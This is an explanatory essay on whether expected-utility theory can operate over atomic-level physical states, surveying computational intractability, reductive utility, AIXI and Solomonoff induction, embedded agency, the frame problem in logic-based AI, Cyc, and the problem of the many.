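# Can expected utility be applied to a world of atoms? The computational cost of representing objects and motion

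## What the claim says, and the ideas behind it

Expected-utility theory describes how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Suppose a person reaches across a table for the salt and may knock over a cup. Under the theory, she should list the possible outcomes, give each a number for how much she likes or dislikes it, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. She should do the same for her other options, such as reaching around the cup or asking somebody to pass the salt, and choose the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the theory to model and predict people's choices. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for how people ought to choose, and in much artificial intelligence research it is the assumed model of a machine that acts well.

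None of these uses determines how finely the person should describe what could happen. One possible description is "cup broken". Another is a list of where every atom of the cup ends up, but no person or machine could write that list, let alone one for every way the cup might fall. This leads to a more general claim, that an agent can represent everyday objects and motion tractably only through coarse abstractions that discard most of the physical detail. "Tractably" means that the time and memory needed do not explode as the scene grows. If the claim is right, expected-utility reasoning about a real table must use such abstractions to work.

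### Expected utility, and what a state may be

The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a)·U(s)

The sum runs over the states s that might result. P(s|a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and the utility function U assigns each state a number that expresses how much the agent prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she ends up dry and carrying it whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6·0 + 0.4·10 = 4, so she should take it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.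 If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but she should leave the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4.

The sum is this short because states, acts and outcomes in the encyclopedia's set-up are all sets of possibilities. "It rains" covers every way it could rain, and "cup broken" covers every pattern of shards on the floor. At the other extreme, s can stand for a single possibility, an atomic-level state that completely describes the cup, the table, the arm and whatever else matters, particle by particle. A cup alone contains far more atoms than any computer has memory cells. The formula has the same form in both cases, but the number of terms and the computation each one requires are different.

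States can also differ in how much time they cover. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, separates a snapshot of the universe at one instant from its whole history, and observes that many ordinary goals concern histories. Someone who wants to play a great song in full would not be satisfied with playing the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. A snapshot that includes velocities records which way the cup is moving at that instant, but reaching, tipping and spilling are patterns over many instants. An agent that cares about them needs states that cover a stretch of time or include some record of what came before.

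### Coarse states and symbols

An abstraction is a rule that maps detailed states to coarser ones. If x is an atomic-level state and φ is the rule, then φ(x) = "the cup is on the table" for every arrangement of particles in which the cup rests there. A coarse state is the group of all x that φ maps to the same value, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. People estimate this probability directly from experience with cups, rather than by computing the sum.

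Any agent that predicts what will happen next has a world model, the part of it that makes those predictions. According to *Values*, an undated page of a wiki on the theory of agents, an agent's values must ultimately refer to the contents of this model, which is typically "an enormously reduced representation of the world". As a result, where the model is wrong, it is unclear how good the actual state of the world is by the agent's own standards.

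For decades AI researchers wrote world models by hand. A classical symbolic model describes the world in logical sentences, such as On(cup, table), or discrete variables, with explicit rules for how actions change them. A rule for picking up the cup might require On(cup, table) and an empty hand, then delete On(cup, table) and add Holding(cup). A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, only adds and deletes these sentences, so it doesn't need to represent physical atoms.

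So On(cup, table) is already a very coarse abstraction. It is true both of a cup in the middle of the table and of a cup with a third of its base over the edge, a difference that matters to someone reaching for the salt. A designer can add another symbol, NearEdge(cup), but only after noticing the need for it. Symbolic models are one family of abstractions among several, and they have never tracked atoms, so the impossibility of tracking atoms is no evidence against them.

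*Learning in Worlds with Objects* (2001), a paper on machines that learn about "real things, like cups, tables, and possibly meetings", lists three problems with logic: inference is intractable, nothing grounds the symbols in perception, and the sentences cannot express uncertainty. Logic also faces the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Attaching probabilities to sentences deals with uncertainty but doesn't solve the other problems. Ngo finds even probabilistic sentences inadequate, and in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) proposes that truth itself should come in degrees and that ideal reasoners should work with models instead of propositions that are simply true or false. The proposal has some appeal in cases like a cup resting half on the table and half on a book.

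### Four complaints in one

The claim has no single author. It combines arguments from physics, complexity theory, AI and decision theory, and includes four objections to atomic-level states, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

An atom-by-atom description of even one state of the world is a list too long to store. An agent that does not know which state it is in has a much worse problem, since it needs a probability for each possible state. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 independent yes-or-no propositions, which Schwarz calls "an absurdly small number". They combine into 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a full table of probabilities and utilities needs twice as many entries. That count assumes the table has no structure. If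 the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, about a million utilities are enough, and if the values of those 20 can be added together, 40 numbers will do.

Atomic-level states take too much computation to predict. The expected utility formula includes P(s|a), the probability of state s given action a, so the agent has to predict the results of each action. To predict a reach for a cup at the atomic level, it would have to follow the particles of the arm, the sleeve, the cup and the air between them through the whole movement, and repeat this for every starting arrangement it cannot rule out.

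It is hard to read objects and motion from a list of atoms. An agent with a perfect list and a perfect forecast still does not know whether the cup broke, because the list has no entry for cups. Abram Demski makes a similar point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues that if the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty and consciousness, the utility function must itself contain a beauty-detector and a consciousness-detector. For the person at the table, it must contain a cup-detector and something that recognises a fall.

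Finally, there are too many of them to choose among. Choices come in sequences, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. Schwarz calculates that with only 100 possible states at each moment, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories of length ten, a one followed by twenty zeros. Coarse descriptions, which treat objects as whole things already picked out and named, have this problem too. *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025), a paper on robot planning, notes that in some hard planning domains the size of a policy (a rule that fixes what to do in every state) grows exponentially with the number of objects.

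### Unaffordable, intractable, undecidable

"Impossible to compute" can mean three things, and arguments about atoms and utilities often slide from one to another.

In the mildest case, the task is finite and the method is known, but the method takes more memory, time or energy than the agent has. Schwarz's table of two quadrillion numbers is an example, since enough hard drives could hold it.

Intractability concerns growth. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the size n of the problem. An exponential such as 2ⁿ eventually outruns every polynomial, so that each added object can double the work. The results that bear on choice and planning use these labels:

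- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest among those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

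Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or PSPACE-complete problem, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. But these labels describe the worst case, so a class of planning problems can be PSPACE-complete even if one problem in it, such as the salt and the cup, is easy.

Undecidability is the strongest of the three. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Demski describes a utility function that has a related problem. An agent gets 10 if it presses a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history of the world day by day can output 10 when it finds the press. If the press never comes, the program searches for ever and can't output −10, because a later press is always possible.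 This problem depends on an endless future, so it doesn't arise when the task is reaching for the salt, which takes two seconds.

Storing one atomic-level state takes a lot of memory, but the amount grows only roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. A table with a probability for every possible state grows exponentially with that number. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length, although a clever algorithm may not need to visit them all. Showing that a computation needs more resources than anyone has therefore doesn't show that it is intractable. Nor does tractable mean feasible, since a method whose work grows only as n² is tractable by definition but still hopeless when n is the number of atoms in a cup.

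### Maximising without calculating

Much of the authority of expected utility comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They began with preferences instead of numbers. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which spreads probabilities over a finite set of outcomes, and her preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out as axioms:

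- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then putting B in the place of A inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse.

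An agent meets these conditions if and only if some utility function on the outcomes represents her preferences, meaning that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The encyclopedia illustrates how the numbers are assigned with a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Whoever constructs the scale does this arithmetic, not the traveller.

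The theorem doesn't specify how fine-grained outcomes must be, or require anyone to compute with the utility function. According to encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, an agent need not see herself as maximising expected utility or even have the concept. Schwarz adds that calculation can be a bad idea by the theory's own standard. If working out whether to turn left or right takes time and effort, it is generally better just to turn one way, and a musician who tried to compute the expected utility of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Habits and standing plans may be ways to maximise expected utility with little effort.

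This answers the crude objection that a rational person would have to sum over atoms before making even a simple choice. But something in the agent must still produce choices that fit together across an enormous set of lotteries. Schwarz grants that several parts of the ideal model, including the maximising principle, are computationally intractable, so real agents apparently could not conform to it. Fitting a utility function to an agent's preferences also doesn't show that the agent has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, with observing that the same preferences also fit a description of the agent as someone who does not maximise expected utility at all.

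### Four positions

People who accept that nobody can compute expected utility atom by atom still disagree about what s should stand for in the formula and whether to keep the formula.

- Reductive utility is Demski's name for a view that Demski goes on to reject: utility is a computable function of complete physical configurations of the universe, whatever shortcuts an agent takes in practice.
- Sceptics hold that objects and motion defeat hand-written symbols and expected utility alike, so that an agent in a real room needs some other way to represent things and to act.
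- Defenders of coarse states reply that expected utility needs only the distinctions that matter to the decision, and that "cup broken" and "cup intact" are perfectly good values of s.
- On the propositional view, which Demski builds on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, utility attaches to propositions such as "the cup broke", and there need be no most detailed level beneath them from which their utilities derive.

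## The view that utility belongs to complete physical states

Suppose two worlds match in the position and motion of every particle throughout their histories. If a cup breaks in one, it breaks in the other, and its owner is just as sorry. Most people with a scientific outlook believe, roughly, that neither the cup nor the sorrow can differ unless the underlying matter does. If they are right, an agent with complete preferences has no grounds for ranking one of these worlds above the other, and a function of the physical facts can express everything she wants.

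The function is easy to construct on paper. Let x be a complete physical history of the world, let φ be the abstraction that maps x to "cup broken" or "cup intact", and let V be the utilities she assigns to those two coarse states. Then

U(x) = V(φ(x))

is a utility function on complete physical histories, and it agrees with V about every cup. Someone who cares only about cups, friends and music can therefore accept that utility belongs to physical states without changing a single preference. The view also makes room for preferences about things the agent never sees. A woman may want her grandmother's cup to be intact in its locked cupboard, and a perfect replica would not give her what she wants, even if she never found out about the swap.

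This is the view that Demski calls reductive utility. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* sets it out, in order to oppose it, as three tenets:

- The possibilities over which a rational agent spreads her beliefs are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe.
- A utility function represents her preferences by assigning a number to each of these worlds.
- The function is computable. Given a description of a world and a margin of error, some program prints the utility to within that margin and stops.

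Demski had never seen anyone defend the whole view in writing and acknowledged the risk of attacking a straw man. But Ben Pace, who reviewed the essay, said he had held the view and felt dread at seeing it criticised. The first two tenets can stand without the third, and Demski later conceded that including it made the view more extreme than it had to be.

Those two already require a lot of computation, because they put φ, the cup-detector, inside the utility function. The detector must return an answer for every possible arrangement of matter, including paper cups, half-fired cups and cups with a hairline crack. The argument from physical twins shows that such a rule exists if the agent's preferences are complete, but not that she has ever decided how a cracked cup compares with a chipped one, or that anyone could write the rule down.

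The detector also depends on current physics. A detector written in terms of indivisible atoms would have become obsolete when electrons were discovered, even though people's preferences about cups had not changed. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, which occurs when the things a goal refers to are missing from a better model of the world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant suggest that people keep their values through such crises because they do not define those values at the lowest level.

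### What a computable utility function leaves out

The third tenet is natural if an agent chooses by searching for the option with the highest utility, because she then has to evaluate her utility function, and a brain or a computer can evaluate only computable functions. But requiring computability excludes some preferences that are simple to state.

Demski's button is an example of a utility function that no program can compute. The utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Each world can be written as an endless string of digits, one per day, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. Suppose a program could compute the utility of every string to within 1. For the string of endless zeros, it would have to print roughly −10 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first 500. It would then print the same answer for a world in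 which the press comes on day 501, because the first 500 digits are the same, but the correct utility of that world is 10. A program that read more digits before stopping would make the same error when the press came later still.

A computable utility function must be continuous, which here means that two worlds that match for long enough must have nearly the same utility. This excludes a wish that the cup never break, if a break would matter equally whenever it happened. The wish becomes computable if the owner cares only about the next hundred years, because a program can then read about 36,500 digits and stop, or if she cares half as much about each year as about the one before.

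An advocate of reductive utility may count the exclusion of discontinuous preferences as a benefit, since they can leave an agent with no best course of action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which an agent earns 1 − 1/t if she first acts at step t, and nothing if she never acts. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and acting one step later always earns more. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. But Demski's button also has an optimal policy, because pressing it today earns the full 10. Continuity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a best policy, and the computability requirement rules out harmless preferences along with those that leave no best policy.

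Whether this is a real loss depends on whether anyone has such preferences, and Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer of the essay, doubts that anyone does. Even a computable function may take too long for anyone to evaluate, since a function counts as computable even if its program takes 10¹⁰⁰ years to stop.

### An ideal to be approximated

*Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible*, a forum post, argues that no physically possible computer could find the actions that maximise a non-trivial utility function over states of the real world within the lifetime of the universe. Its author admits to relying mostly on intuitions about exponential growth. A defender of reductive utility can grant the point and reply that the function is an ideal, which real agents approximate with whatever shortcuts they have. Two constructions from the theory of computation are ideals in the same sense.

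Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ideal method of prediction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, and favours short programs. The probability it gives to a string of data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and length is in bits. Suppose x records whether the cup was in its place each morning, and it has been there 1,000 times in a row. One program prints "yes" for ever. Another prints "yes" 1,000 times and then "no", but it needs about ten more bits to store the number 1,000, so it has about a thousandth of the weight. The method therefore expects the cup to be there tomorrow. Its total error, on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any rival computable predictor by no more than roughly the length of the rival's program, however long the data run on.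 But no algorithm can compute M exactly, because that would mean settling which programs ever produce more output. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, treats the method as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. The agent acts in steps, and after each action it receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. If it has two steps to live, the expected utility of its first action a₁ is

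EU(a₁) = Σₑ₁ maxₐ₂ Σₑ₂ (r₁ + r₂)·ξ(e₁e₂|a₁a₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the percepts, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards they contain, and ξ is Solomonoff's weighting applied to programs that take actions as input and output percepts. The agent averages over what it might perceive after a₁, assumes it will then pick the best second action for each case, and averages again. AIXI chooses the a₁ with the highest result. A longer lifetime only adds more pairs of max and Σ. This is the ordinary expected-utility formula, with histories of actions and percepts as its states.

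Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes a good case for studying AIXI, an agent nobody can build. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined what driving well means. AIXI is a proposed definition of the whole problem of intelligent action, and such a definition can be useful before anyone has a practical way to solve the problem. Hutter also describes a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms every agent limited to programs of l bits and t units of time, but its running time is on the order of t·2^l. For programs of only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, 2^l is around 10³⁰¹.

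Approximations that need less computation have had some success. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, acknowledge that this theory is arguably not the main force behind modern AI, but suggest that training a large model to predict internet text amounts to a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method. This after-the-fact interpretation shows that the ideal can describe a successful technique, which is weaker evidence than if engineers had used the ideal to develop it.

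AIXI is not an example of reductive utility either. Its utility is the reward it receives as input, so it would be indifferent between the grandmother's cup and the replica if both produced the same percepts. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with any continuous utility function, but that function still takes histories of actions and percepts, not physical configurations. A defender of reductive utility can cite AIXI to show that an unreachable ideal may be respectable and precise, but would still have to supply the cup-detector.

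### Simulating universes and thinking

Richard Ngo doubts that ideals of this kind reveal much about reasoning. *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) disputes the belief that ideal Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent updates probabilities over every possible hypothesis, is the standard by which to understand lesser reasoners. Ngo borrows the philosopher Ned Block's example of Blockhead, an imaginary machine that is a gigantic lookup table. If the table contained the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead would behave like a perfect superintelligence for a million years. But studying it would not teach anyone how to reason, because it only looks up entries.

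Ngo argues that Solomonoff induction is misleading in the same way. It has to list all possible programs to cover every way the universe could be, and it can test each program against a new observation only by running the universe it describes up to that moment. Ngo calls this "simulating every logically possible universe", which is different from thinking, even if the two give the same answers in the limit of infinite computation.

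Ngo adds a dialogue in which a literal-minded agnostic tries to act more like an ideal reasoner. She proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, and stop testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, since an ideal reasoner gains nothing from doing so. Her Bayesian friend sensibly rejects each proposal as impractical, but this advice comes from experience with limited minds rather than from the ideal.

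One commenter under the post replies by comparing Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, and thermodynamic equations don't improve a car by themselves, but a good engine designer still knows the theory. The commenter expects a good AI designer to know Solomonoff induction for the same reason. Another commenter lists other useful limits, including the thermodynamics of infinitely many particles and the analysis of algorithms on ever larger inputs.

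These replies show that an unattainable ideal can still be useful, but not that this one is as useful as Carnot's. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most 1 − 300/600, or half, of its heat into work. An engineer can measure how far a real engine falls short of that limit, and can see that a hotter source would raise it. A designer can't make a comparable measurement of how far a robot falls short of AIXI, because nobody can compute AIXI's expected reward.

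AIXI's choices also depend on how it weights its hypotheses at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. If that policy yields reasonably good rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is wrong. An agent with the wrong starting weights might never pick up a cup with its left hand, and it would still be an instance of AIXI, the ideal agent.

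Ngo's argument is also limited. Blockhead shows that perfect behaviour is no evidence of internal reasoning, which counts against using the ideal to explain how agents think or to tell them what to do next. The ideal could still be a correct standard for judging which choices are good, because a standard doesn't need to work the way the chooser does. For example, a chess engine can identify a player's mistakes without thinking like the player.

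In 2021 Ngo published *Excerpt from Arbital Solomonoff induction dialogue*, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the Bayesian ideal. Ngo said their views were closer than he had thought. In the dialogue, a sceptical computer scientist suggests that Solomonoff induction might favour programs that reason well without itself being good reasoning, much as natural selection produced human intelligence without explaining how it works. The character defending the method agrees.

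A commenter on the excerpt argues that even if a method is unbeatable with infinite computing power, another may beat it on any particular finite machine. Someone with a huge but finite computer would still want sampling tricks and ways of simulating only the relevant parts of the world. A second commenter objects that a large enough computer could run the crude method well enough, because it could hold the entire physical universe as one hypothesis. This may be true, but the computer would be too large to fit in the universe.

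### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* is about that problem. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is acting in the real world. Alexei is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game it might be. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and smaller than it. To model that world in every detail, she would have to include a complete model of herself, which would take up all the room she has and leave none for modeling the cup.

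AIXI is like Alexei in that nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is also uncomputable, but it considers only computable worlds, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. Researchers have partly fixed this with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that consult the same device. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. With such an oracle, AIXI can treat agents like itself as part of the world, but it still needs unlimited computation.

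The claim that Emmy cannot hold a full model needs qualifying, because a complete description of a universe might be short if it consists of some laws and a simple starting condition. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent could know both. Emmy would still be unable to work out most of what the laws and starting condition imply, so she could know the true physics and not know whether the cup was about to fall. Standard Bayesian theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that an agent already knows every consequence of her beliefs.

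Demski and Garrabrant support studying a model that nobody could run, provided that it captures something about the agents people want to understand. They object that AIXI succeeds by avoiding some of the problems an embedded agent has to solve, such as deciding what to leave out. AIXI keeps every computable hypothesis in full detail, so it never has to decide whether the cup's exact temperature is worth remembering. Emmy has to make such decisions before she can assign a probability or a utility to anything. The formula U(x) = V(φ(x)) does not help her make them, because it takes φ as given and produces a utility function on physical states whether φ is a useful abstraction or a useless one.

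## The view that objects and motion defeat symbolic models and expected utility

In classical AI, programmers chose the abstraction φ by hand. Sceptics think these programmers ran into trouble because no set of sentences written in advance can describe everything real objects do when people move them, so better choices of φ would not have solved the problem. They think expected utility has the same problem, because it needs states with more exact boundaries than cups and spills have.

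### Moving a cup in logic

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963, is a way to describe change in ordinary logic. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Facts that can vary, which logicians call fluents, carry the situation as an extra argument. Suppose a blue cup starts on the table:

On(cup, table, S₀)

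Colour(cup, blue, S₀)

The effect of moving any object x onto any surface y is

On(x, y, do(move(x, y), s))

It follows that after move(cup, shelf) the cup is on the shelf. It does not follow that the cup is still blue. A conclusion follows only if it holds in every case the premises allow, and these premises allow a world in which moving a cup turns it red. To exclude that world, the programmer has to add

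Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(move(z, y), s))

In words, moving something does not change the colour of any object. This is a frame axiom. The programmer needs similar axioms for the cup's shape, the teapot's position and whether the door is open, and then needs them all again for pouring, wiping and switching on the light. With M actions and N changeable facts, the total is almost M × N, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A kitchen with 50 actions and 200 facts therefore needs up to 10,000 axioms just to state what stays the same. Brachman and Levesque allow two axioms for each pair of an action and a fact in their lecture slides, *Actions* (2005), which would bring the total to about 20,000. They point out that a complete set would also have to state that electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change the colour of objects.

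McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A natural remedy is a general rule that nothing changes unless there is a reason for it to change. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, and conclusions drawn from this rule must be withdrawn when somebody adds an exception, such as moving the cup into a pot of paint. Researchers invented new logics that allow exceptions, but these had problems too. In a famous test case, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey. The turkey should die, but in another possible story the gun unloads itself for no reason during the wait and the turkey lives. Something changes in both stories, so a presumption against change is not enough to rule out the second.

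Ray Reiter found a simpler way out in 1991, and Brachman and Levesque work through it for breakage. The programmer lists everything that can break an object (someone drops it and it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it) and everything that can undo the damage (someone repairs it). She then assumes that the lists are complete. If a cup was intact and is now broken, one of the listed causes must have occurred. Leaving out the name of the robot that does the dropping and repairing, all this fits into one successor-state axiom:

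Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡ [a = drop(x) and Fragile(x)] or [a = explode(b) for some b next to x in s] or [Broken(x, s) and a ≠ repair(x)]

The sign ≡ means "exactly when". Moving the cup to the shelf is neither a drop nor an explosion, so an intact cup stays intact without a frame axiom. Because a stands for any action, the same line also covers Canadian elections. Describing the kitchen now takes 200 of these axioms, one for each fact, plus 50 that specify when each action is possible and some that state that actions with different names are different actions.

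The axioms stay short only if few actions affect each fact, which depends on the choice of vocabulary. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logicians can handle fridgeons with one short definition. But a programmer who described the kitchen atom by atom would have the same difficulty without any contrived words, because a moving hand pushes air and so changes the positions of countless particles. Reiter's method works well because predicates such as On and Broken are coarse.

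Reiter's axioms solve the problem of writing down what stays the same, but not the problem of reasoning with it efficiently, a distinction made in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999). A program that uses the axioms directly may have to carry each of the 200 facts forward through every action, including the facts that never change. Brachman and Levesque add that the basic calculus cannot represent continuous actions, such as pushing an object from A to B. The cup is on the table in one situation and on the shelf in the next, and never anywhere between. This is a serious gap for an objection about motion, though later logics have added time, simultaneous actions and continuous change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

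Two related problems have proved harder. One is the qualification problem, which is that the list of conditions that could make an action fail has no natural end. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if it is holding nothing else, the object isn't heavy and the robot is next to it. But it will still fail if somebody has glued the object to the table, or if the object's handle is greasy. McCarthy's example was the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car. Logics with exceptions help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* notes, because a programmer can keep the rule as a default and add qualifications later, but somebody still has to think of each qualification.

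The ramification problem is the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. If a suitcase opens only when both of its locks are open, releasing the left lock opens it only if the right one is already open. Moving a cup also moves the tea and the spoon inside it. A programmer can write each of these effects into a successor-state axiom, but the axiom for the spoon's position then has to cover every way of moving every container that might hold a spoon. Most symbolic programs instead update only the facts that an action directly concerns, a shortcut that the AI researcher Drew McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. This is fast, but a robot that took the cup out of a cupboard might later look in the cupboard for the spoon that was in the cup.

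### Writing down common sense

Hayes thought researchers had been working on problems that were too small. In his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978, he proposed that a committee write down, in logic, everything ordinary people know about the physical world. Each member would take a cluster of related ideas, such as support, containers or movement. Nobody would write a program until the theory was largely complete, because the compromises needed to make a program run would spoil the theory.

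Hayes worked out one cluster in depth, that of liquids. Liquids are hard to describe in logic, which describes relations between individual things, because they don't come divided into individual things. One solution is to treat whatever liquid a container holds as a single object, so that "the tea in the cup" remains the same object while someone sips it and tops it up. Spilling the tea ends that object even though the liquid still exists. Hayes therefore also followed liquid through connected stretches of space and time, which he called histories. A spill is one history that begins in the cup, continues over the edge of the table and ends in a puddle.

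The manifesto won many admirers, but the committee never met. Anyone who tried to follow the manifesto soon found it unclear what belonged in the theory. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is in the room. Much physical knowledge is also spatial and hard to put into words. Most people can see that a small bump on a screw will cause more trouble than a small pit, but few could describe the shape of a screw. Later researchers mostly settled for microworlds, each covering a narrow range of behaviour. In a microworld for cutting solid objects, for instance, the blade annihilates whatever material it passes through. This predicts the shapes of the pieces exactly, but the microworld has no forces, so a blunt knife cuts as well as a sharp one.

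In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down all of common sense by hand. He expected that once Cyc had enough of it, it would start to learn by reading and by running its own experiments. The axioms described in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, while cutting a table in half doesn't give you two tables. By then his team had spent 100 person-years writing about a million such axioms, using about 100,000 general concepts.

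In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which draws on archival research, puts the final figures at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Cyc did find customers, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version for banks that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

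Cyc's failure is good evidence that the number of rules was never the main obstacle to hand-written common sense, though a single, secretive project cannot prove that the approach is impossible. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, argued that the obstacle was deciding which rules are relevant, because relevance depends on context. If a robot takes a cup from the cupboard while making tea, the relevant consequence is that somebody can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning, the relevant consequence is that a patch of shelf is now bare. A programmer might write rules for recognising the context, but the robot would need a wider context to know when to apply those rules, and so on without end. McDermott answered that people also overlook consequences, so a robot need not be perfect. This is fair, but it doesn't explain how people manage to overlook mostly the unimportant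 ones.

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their sensors, with no central model of the world. Dreyfus thought this avoided the problem instead of solving it, since the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. The products of iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, suggest that Dreyfus had a point. Its first Roomba vacuum cleaners did not map the room, but from 2015 the company sold models that do. Neural networks have since learned to answer everyday questions about cups and spoons, and to control robot arms, without anyone writing frame axioms for them. This supports Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules, but it is not evidence against expected utility, because a learned world model can supply probabilities just as a hand-written one can.

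### Where a cup ends

A world model that includes cups, whether learned or hand-written, has to group some arrangements of matter together as cups. In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger published a puzzle about such groupings, called the problem of the many. Suppose that 50 atoms on the surface of a cup are so loosely attached that nothing settles whether they are part of it. Each way of choosing which of these atoms to include gives a slightly different lump of china, so there are more than a quadrillion lumps. Each lump has a handle and holds tea. If one of them is a cup, it is hard to see why the others are not, so there seem to be either more than a quadrillion cups on the table or none.

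The puzzle makes little difference to everyday actions such as reaching for the salt. When one of the lumps hits the floor and shatters, all the others do too, so "the cup broke" is true whichever lump is the cup.

Damage is a harder case, because the answer does depend on where the line is drawn. If someone grinds a cup away grain by grain, it eventually stops being a cup, but no single grain seems to make the difference. An agent who assigns a utility of 10 to having a cup and 0 to having a shard needs a cut-off, and wherever she puts it, losing one grain lowers her utility by 10 while losing the grain before it changes nothing. She can avoid the jump by letting utility decline smoothly as more china is lost, but then she needs a good measure of the loss. Weight is a poor one, since losing the handle matters more than losing the same weight from the base.

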